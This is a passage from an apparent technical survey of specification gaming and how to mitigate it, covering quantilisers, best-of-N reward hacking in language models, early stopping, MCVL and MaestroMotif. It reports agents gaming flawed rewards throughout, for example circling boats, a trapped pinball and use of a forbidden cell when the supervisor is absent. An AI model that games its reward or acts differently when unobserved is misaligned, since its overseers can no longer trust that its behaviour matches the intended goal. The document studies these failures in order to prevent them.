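Most real tasks don't let an agent collect reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues point out that picking at random among high-scoring policies can fail badly, because most of them may be different routes to the same corrupt state. Their general version picks among policies that get their rewards from different states, but it has to evaluate every policy first, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

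Skills might make quantilising more practical. A controller with 20 long skills could try each one and quantilise over the list. A flat agent could not do this with all its policies. But the designer's list then serves as the trusted distribution. If three skills keep the striker near the ball in slightly different ways and one shoots, and all four pass the cut-off, the striker will shoot only a quarter of the time.

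Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantiliser playing CoastRunners could choose from a large range of winning policies by giving up only about 20 percent of the observed reward. This depends on which other policies score that well. Clumsier ways of circling the lagoon may also outscore an ordinary race, and a quantiliser choosing from a distribution with many of them would still mostly circle. A distribution based on human play would be safer, because few people circle.

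### Tests with human demonstrations

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) trained quantilisers to imitate only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy returns. Carey compared them with agents that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy.

The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy rewards in Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly. The proxy rewarded being far to the right, and the car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce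 indefinitely.

The quantilisers achieved a higher true reward than the agents that maximised the proxy in every task. In Hopper, imitating the top 1 percent of demonstrations also worked much better than imitating all of them, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilising outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but this holds across the tasks only for the baselines that maximised the proxy. Imitation is the more important baseline, because a designer who has demonstrations can always use it instead.

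The size of the data sets may explain part of this. The top 1 percent was about 38 of Hopper's 3,835 demonstrations but fewer than four of Video Pinball's 380, too few for a network to learn much about the game.

Carey also showed that the k/q guarantee depends on the unstated part of the goal having an upper limit. Without that limit, a few low-scoring demonstrations could be so valuable in ways the proxy misses that they make up for harm done by the high-scoring ones. A quantiliser would discard these valuable demonstrations and keep the harmful ones, so plain imitation has the best guarantee in that case. Video Pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the k/q guarantee applied, since trapping the ball could only lose true reward, but quantilising still didn't beat imitation there.

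### Who sets the cut-off?

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple. It asks where trusted distributions come from and who decides how much risk is acceptable. It also warns that making the cut-off stricter will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

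The soccer table shows this pattern. As q falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the average proxy return rises steadily from 21 to 30, so someone who watched only the proxy would keep lowering q. Over the same range, the share of episodes with a goal falls from 90 percent to zero.

Part of the answer is that the bound limits how suddenly the agent can fail. Halving q at most doubles the probability of any exploit, so a designer who lowers q in small steps and watches the agent gets some warning. The formula from Everitt and colleagues gives the cut-off if the designer knows roughly what share of states is corrupt, but it's hard to see how anyone would know that without already having found most of the corrupt states. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that strong optimisation is safe only if extreme errors in the proxy are rarer than extreme successes at the real goal, and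 that nobody can check this in advance without a precise statement of the goal.

The dependence on the trusted distribution is a harder problem. If every high-scoring behaviour in that distribution is an exploit, choosing among them at random still produces an exploit. The bound also weakens quickly when an agent quantilises each decision separately. With q at one half, an exploit that takes ten decisions can become up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. A quantiliser has to choose whole courses of behaviour to keep its guarantee, which is another reason to prefer a controller that makes a few choices, each covering many steps.

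*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* objects that quantilising still relies on a proxy function for what people want, and explores agents that don't use one.

### More candidates, worse answers

Best-of-N sampling, now used with language models, is closely related to quantilising. The model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than N times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one, so best-of-N has the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 1/N.

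*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The model writes each of the first two 49 percent of the time and the third 2 percent of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores slightly higher than the best one.

Without selection, the average quality is 0.74. Picking the best of two answers raises it to 0.81, and the best of four to 0.84, because selection mostly removes the second answer. As N grows further, the third answer appears among the candidates more often. The average falls below the unselected level at N = 19 and is 0.47 at N = 100. A quantiliser with q = 0.5, which keeps the top half of the distribution, gives 0.88, higher than best-of-N at any N.

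*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold and derives equations for finding it in best-of-N and two related methods. The equations contain the true reward, so a designer needs a way to measure true quality to solve them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also describes performance that rises and then falls as N grows. It makes the reward estimates more pessimistic rather than holding the choice closer to the model's usual answers. It notes that a rival method is provably optimal only if the reward model is accurate, on average, for the answers the model normally writes. A serious error on an answer that appears once in a million barely affects that average.

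### Stopping before the true reward falls

A designer can also stop training early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this could help. They generated thousands of small environments with up to 512 states, and made each proxy by mixing the true reward with an unrelated random one. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly, from random behaviour up to the policy that scored best on the proxy. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell.

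In the other four-fifths, full optimisation did at least as well as stopping at any earlier point. The proportion is probably weak evidence about rewards that people write, because the errors in those rewards aren't random. In Pan and colleagues' tests, larger networks lowered the true reward for five of nine proxies.

The paper explains this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as weights. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that always take the same action in a given state. Training moves through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it hits a face, it can't go further in that direction, so it slides along the face, which may lower the true reward.

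A simplified striker shows the effect in two dimensions. The striker has three minutes. A goal takes two minutes and earns 1 point, and standing by the ball earns 1 point a minute. If x is the average number of goals and y the minutes spent standing, then

2x + y ≤ 3, proxy reward = x + y, true reward = x

An untrained striker does neither. Training raises x and y together until the striker has used all its available time, with one goal, one minute of standing and a proxy reward of 2. After that, the striker can increase its proxy reward only by replacing goals with standing, and it ends with no goals, three minutes of standing and a proxy reward of 3. The true reward rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0.

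Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for when to stop. The designer supplies an angle θ, the largest angle that might separate the proxy's direction from the true reward's. Training stops when the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below

sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's direction)

For the striker, the true angle is 45 degrees and the limit is 1. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit and the second gains 0.45, which is below the limit, so training stops at the corner between them, with one goal. But if the designer believed the angle was at most 18 degrees, the limit would be 0.44. The second stretch would then be above the limit, and training would continue until the striker stopped scoring.

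With the correct angle, the rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but it lost on average between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. This is because the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle would start to fall, even though most of them, and usually the true one, would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues concede that it can do worse than simply optimising the proxy, and recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

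The angle plays the same role here as the cut-off does for quantilisers. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, or from how much data went into a learned reward. If the estimate is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about large models, whose developers currently watch for warning signs and stop training when they appear. Reducing optimisation pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward, so they recommend changing the reward as well as limiting how far the policy moves.

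### Screening what the agent learns from

All of these methods limit how far an agent pursues its reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, instead limit which experiences it learns from. Their method, MCVL, begins with data that contain no exploits. From these the agent learns to predict rewards and to estimate long-run values. After that, it checks any step whose observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction:

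1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new step in its data and one without.
2. It runs both copies and scores their behaviour with its current predictions of reward and value.
3. It keeps the new step only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

In a task called Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives it 5 points each time it steps there, and using the cell repeatedly moves the box down. A copy of the agent trained on one of these rewards keeps returning to the cell. The agent's existing reward model doesn't predict the 5 points and counts only the box moving down, so the copy scores worse and the agent discards the step.

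Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Ordinary agents exploited the rewards. MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, although training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

In one control experiment, they dropped the screening, froze the reward model after its initial training, and trained the agent on the model's predictions instead of the observed reward. These agents matched the ones trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. So in those five, a reward learned from clean data was enough, and the screening added little.

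The best evidence for the screening comes from Absent Supervisor, where the shortest path to a goal crosses a forbidden cell. In the clean data, a supervisor is always present and the agent is always penalised for using the cell. In the full task, the supervisor is present only half the time. With the frozen reward model and no screening, nine out of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward, while MCVL avoided the cell. The remaining task, Tomato Watering, doesn't allow a fair comparison because MCVL also had a model of the environment that the exploit couldn't distort.

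MCVL guarantees that if the agent's scores are always within ε of the true return, no accepted step makes the forecast policy worse by more than 2ε. This guarantee applies to each step separately, so small losses could add up over many steps. The error ε can also be large. With the settings for the grid tasks, its bound is 15.7 times the largest error in predicted reward plus about a fifth of the largest error in estimated value.

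Opryshko and colleagues also tested whether a penalty for straying from a safe policy, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, could have achieved the same result. For each grid task, they looked for a penalty strength that would rank the good policy above both the safe starting policy and the exploit. In Rocks and Diamonds, no such strength existed in any run, and in Box Moving, one existed in at most 60 percent of runs. The good policies differed so much from the starting ones that a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the good policies. They compared three finished policies per run rather than training agents with the penalty, so a penalised agent might have found another acceptable policy.

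MCVL depends on initial training with the clean data. Without that training, it exploited Box Moving as much as an ordinary agent did. Opryshko and colleagues got the data for the grid tasks by building a version of each task with the exploit removed, which requires knowing what the exploit is. For the robots, data from random movement was enough, because random movement rarely triggered the faults.

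They also acknowledge that MCVL might not have stopped the CoastRunners boat. The targets in the lagoon pay the same reward as targets anywhere else on the course, so a reward model trained on ordinary racing would reward them too. An agent that then discovered circling would score it highly and accept it.

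## Skills with rewards of their own: MaestroMotif and rewards written in language

Quantilisers and MCVL limit how an agent responds to a flawed reward, but the agent still receives that reward. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained skills for the game NetHack without using the game score, and gave each skill its own reward based on a short English description. They had a language model write the controller as a program, also without using the score. The score is a flawed reward because an agent can raise it by killing weak monsters near the top of the dungeon.

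### From a description to a skill

The researchers began by describing five skills in a sentence or two each. The Discoverer explores the current level, fights monsters and collects items. The Descender and the Ascender look for stairs down and up. The Merchant sells items to shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out which items are cursed.

Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, then compared pairs of game situations and chose the one that better fit a skill's description. The original Motif gave its model only the game's messages. MaestroMotif added the dungeon level, the character's experience level and the changes over the last 100 steps. Without these statistics, performance fell to about 30 percent of its full level.

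A network then turned the preferences into rewards with the same formula as in Motif, but each skill got its own reward. The Descender's reward should be higher just after the character goes down a level than just after it goes up, and the opposite should hold for the Ascender's.

A larger version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, wrote code for when each skill could start and when it should end. It also turned an English instruction into a controller for use during training. The controller has the agent explore each level down to a set depth and then climb back up, switching to the Merchant or Worshipper skill when that skill's conditions are met. The model tested the controller on a simulated run and could revise it up to three times.

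The agent then learned the skills with PPO. Whenever the controller picked a skill, the agent learned to maximise that skill's reward until the skill ended. After training, a person can describe a new task in words, and the larger model writes a new controller for it without any further training of the skills.

### Places the score doesn't lead to

The table compares MaestroMotif with two flat agents that trained separately for each task. One learned from a reward for completing the task plus the game score. The other was an ordinary Motif agent, whose single reward came from a language model's preferences based on the task description. An agent succeeded at the Delphi task if it reached the Delphi, the level where the Oracle lives, so it couldn't succeed by hallucinating an Oracle on the first level.

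| Destination | MaestroMotif | Task reward plus score | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 3.2% | 9% |
| Delphi | 29% | 0% | 2% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif also completed 0.66 transactions with shopkeepers per game on average, compared with 0.01 for the agent trained on task reward and score.

Poor exploration could explain these gaps just as well as a combined reward with the wrong optimum, because an agent that never reaches the Delphi learns nothing from a reward for reaching it. Klissarov and colleagues also tested agents that earned high scores, including one that imitated an expert player, but these agents rarely reached the same places or dealt with shopkeepers.

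Three longer tasks required the agent to reach several goals in order. In one, the agent had to find the Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then go to the Delphi. MaestroMotif completed this task in 7.9 percent of games. Its success rate was 24.8 percent on a task that involved moving between the first three levels, collecting gold, killing 25 monsters and quitting, and 7.1 percent on one that involved gaining experience, selling an item and surviving. Motif never completed any of the three tasks, and neither did a language model that chose the game's actions directly.

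A program handles such sequences easily because it can record what the agent has already done. But for the task with the meal, a person had supplied most of the plan in the instructions, including how the dungeon's branches connect, which skill finds food and where to go after eating. The language model had to turn this plan into code.

Cupiał and colleagues later gave GPT-5 hand-written programs to call instead of training skills, and it reached the Mines in 47 percent of games, about as often as MaestroMotif. With only the ordinary keys, it got there in 3 percent. The two studies used different action sets and game limits, so their figures can't show which method is better. But the result makes it less likely that MaestroMotif's learned rewards were essential, since programs containing similar knowledge also worked.

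### Why the skills trained together

When Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in separate episodes, most of the skills failed to improve even on their own rewards. A Merchant that starts alone at the top of the dungeon has to learn to find a shop before it can learn to sell anything. When all five skills shared an episode, the simpler ones improved first and took the character to places where the Merchant and the Worshipper could practise, so the training controller provided a curriculum as well as choosing skills.

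The researchers also tried giving a flat agent the same knowledge by adding the skill descriptions, task explanations and generated controller code to the prompt that produced Motif's reward. The agent's success rates hardly changed, at 9 percent for the Mines, 1.7 percent for the Delphi and zero for Minetown. SOL's flat agents had similar trouble using skill rewards in mazes and small dungeons.

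MaestroMotif's five skills share a single neural network, as SOL's do, with an extra input that indicates the active skill. The benefit may therefore come mainly from giving the network this input and rewarding it for the active skill, which is simpler than using five separate policies.

### One reward for what to do, another for how

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, asked what a designer can express by giving the controller and the skills separate rewards. Their method keeps the existing task reward and adds two terms:

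controller's reward = task reward + H(previous skill, state, next skill)

skill's reward = reward for completing the subtask + L(state, current skill, action)

H covers which subtask the agent should do next, and L covers how the agent should do it. A flat reward depends only on the state and the action, so it can't always express either preference.

Suppose a kitchen robot should alternate between fetching apples and eggs, and can reach the same state after delivering either one. A flat reward is then the same in both cases, although the robot should fetch a different item next in each. H can distinguish them because it includes the previous skill. Similarly, if the robot should avoid a stool when fetching an egg but not when fetching an apple, a flat reward can't distinguish the two errands while the robot is empty-handed.

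The proof depends on the state leaving out the last delivered item and the current errand. If the designer added them, a flat reward could express both preferences. SARiCoS similarly added the running total of reward to the striker's state. Separate rewards are still convenient, because a hierarchical agent already keeps track of its skills.

Qian and colleagues tested this in three simulations. In Rescue World, a robot should deliver all supplies of one type before the other and avoid danger zones while carrying them. In iTHOR, a household simulator, the agent should alternate apples and eggs and avoid the stool as described. In Kitchen, the agent should chop vegetables in a set order. GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards of each kind for each simulation. All the agents were hierarchical, so only the rewards differed. The table gives the share of trained policies that followed every preference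 as well as possible.

| Simulation | No added reward | Flat reward added | Separate rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10% | 93% |

The first column is most relevant to whether skills can make up for an incomplete reward. The agents in that column had suitable skills and a sound reward for finishing the job, but no policy followed all the unstated preferences. This is unsurprising, because neither the skills nor the reward favoured one order of deliveries over another.

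The other two columns include only the few policies that completed the task. The 69 percent for Rescue World, for instance, must be nine policies out of 13. But people who watched videos of the agents agreed with the scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the order of deliveries in Rescue World at 4.76 with separate rewards and 2.42 with flat ones. For the chopping order in Kitchen, the ratings were 4.47 and 1.70.

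When experts wrote the rewards, the advantage disappeared in Kitchen, where both kinds produced perfect results. Kitchen's state contained enough information for a flat reward, but GPT-4o had difficulty writing one. In the other two simulations, even the experts' flat rewards never produced a policy that followed all the preferences.

*Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) found a related benefit in a reward model that learns to break up the final return of a long task. In the Unlock environment, the model predicted the return more accurately when it was given the agent's current subgoal than when it used one global breakdown. More accurate prediction speeds up learning, but if the final return is flawed, a model trained to predict it will reproduce the flaw.

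### Paying a model to use its skills

*ARISE* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on mathematics problems and rewarded them directly for using skills. The skills were short written notes on how to solve a type of problem, which the model distilled from its own successful answers. Before attempting a new problem, the model could pick one note to read from a list of ten. A wrong answer earned 0, a correct answer without a note earned 1, and a correct answer with a note earned 2.

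Requiring a correct answer prevents the model from collecting the bonus by attaching irrelevant notes to problems it can't solve. If every use of a note earned the bonus, a wrong answer with a note would earn as much as a correct answer without one.

But the rule doesn't ensure that the note helped. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of a type of problem unaided and only 40 percent after reading a distracting note. It earns 0.6 on average without the note and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 with it. Using a note therefore raises the average reward unless it cuts accuracy by half or more. A bonus of 0.1 would be safer, because the model would then earn only 0.44 with the distracting note.

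In practice the bonus improved accuracy. Removing it reduced the use of notes from 73 to 31 percent and accuracy on a set of Olympiad-level problems from 28.0 to 25.7 percent. ARISE also skips the notes when none seems relevant enough, which probably limits the harm from bad ones. With the bonus in place, picking notes at random still gave 26.3 percent accuracy, so choosing the right note accounted for only part of the gain.

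### When a skill reward is flawed

A reward for a single skill can fail in the same ways as a flat reward for a whole task. One of GPT-4o's flat rewards for the apples and eggs was supposed to give 5 for alternating, but the code checks only that the robot has chosen to pick something up or put something down. At the start of an episode, every such attempt earns 5, whether or not it succeeds. If the simulator allows failed attempts, nine of them earn more than delivering all four items, which earns 10 each. In Rescue World, another reward included a bonus that depended on what the robot had last delivered, but GPT-4o set this value to −1 as a placeholder, so the robot could never earn the bonus.

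Access to the current and previous skill prevents some of these mistakes, but not all. Klissarov and colleagues point out in their survey of hierarchical methods that rewards written in code also depend on someone providing suitable variables. Qian and colleagues discarded rewards whose agents didn't complete the task, but this check can't catch a reward that ignores the preference if its agent still completes the task.

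The best evidence of harm comes from agents that received rewards for following a list of instructions. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used models that score how well an agent's behaviour matches a sentence. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents repeated the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in a certain direction, and neglected harder ones that required good timing. The scores were high even when the researchers reversed the recording or put "do not" in front of the instruction. Agents with these rewards often did worse than agents with only a bonus for exploring.

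Huang and colleagues also found that rewarding behaviour that didn't follow the instruction did more damage than failing to reward behaviour that did. This suggests that a designer should make skill rewards strict, even if the skill then takes longer to learn. The wording of the instruction matters too. In robot tasks such as opening a drawer, *FuRL* (2024) found that a more detailed instruction could speed up learning, while a meaningless one usually led to poor results.

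An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to an exploit. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) trained agents only on a vision-language model's classification of whether they had reached a goal. Both this reward and the true reward rose, with a steady gap between them, and the true reward didn't fall before training ended. It might have fallen with longer training, as it did for Pan and colleagues' agents in Riverraid.

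Splitting a task into skills may reduce the risk of misspecification. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that misspecification becomes more likely when a task is too complex for a single prompt. For example, "find the stairs and go down" is easier to judge than "play NetHack well". A person can also watch one skill at a time and correct its reward without changing the others.

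MaestroMotif's prompts contain several apparent precautions against exploits. The Merchant must not steal, the Discoverer must not drop the items it collects, and no skill may anger the character's god. The Ascender's description favours going up "no matter the consequences", which on the first level would mean leaving the dungeon. The controller avoids this because the published training program sends the character up only from deeper levels.

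MaestroMotif weakens one of Motif's safeguards. Motif reduced the reward for an event each time it recurred in the game, while MaestroMotif counts only occurrences in the last 20 steps. An event that recurs every 25 steps therefore earns its full reward each time, and a skill could learn to keep repeating it. Klissarov and colleagues report no such behaviour, but they judged the skills mainly by success on whole tasks, which wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

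ARISE has a subtler flaw in how it decides which notes to keep on its active list, which is by the average reward that followed their use. Li and colleagues point out that a note can rank highly because the model tends to use it on easy problems, even if it contributes nothing. They track a separate measure of whether notes help, but use it mainly for diagnosis.

### Whether this counts as rewriting the reward

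On one reading, MaestroMotif recovers the goal by bypassing the flawed reward. The researchers described five ordinary activities rather than repairing NetHack's score or working out a formula for good play, and the resulting skills served nine different tasks without new rewards or more training. A single reward for each task, made by much the same method, worked far less well, so the structure of the skills clearly contributed something that a better description alone did not.

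On the other reading, the designers wrote a better specification and put it in the skills. Each skill's reward defines what counts as good behaviour, and the controller's instructions specify when each kind of behaviour is appropriate. If someone reversed the sign of the game score and trained MaestroMotif again on the same recordings, the skills and the controller would come out the same, so the agent can hardly be compensating for flaws in that score.

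The second reading describes MaestroMotif more accurately. It also fits Qian and colleagues' work, which explicitly adds rewards for preferences that the task reward leaves out. Even so, writing five short descriptions and a plan may be much easier than writing one formula that is safe to maximise, and it produces separate pieces that people can inspect.

Skills can also be learned without any new description of good behaviour. Igl, Gambardella and colleagues (2019), in *Multitask Soft Option Learning*, trained skills on several tasks at once, using only those tasks' rewards. On a new task, the agent is penalised for departing from the learned skills, and this penalty acts as a shaping reward. The designers still influence the result by choosing the training tasks. The agent could also still abandon its skills for an exploit in the new task if the reward were high enough.

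Training MaestroMotif's controller on the game score could directly test whether skills make up for a misspecified reward. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could improve the controller, but then ask "what reward would this high level policy optimize?" They tentatively propose another reward from a language model, specific to each task. If the controller were trained on the score instead, it might learn that deeper levels give more points and use the Descender to reach them. Or it might keep calling the Discoverer on the first level as long as there were monsters to kill, much as the learned controller in Kangaroo stayed in the corner with its punching skill. Counting visits to the Mines and the Delphi would show which had happened.
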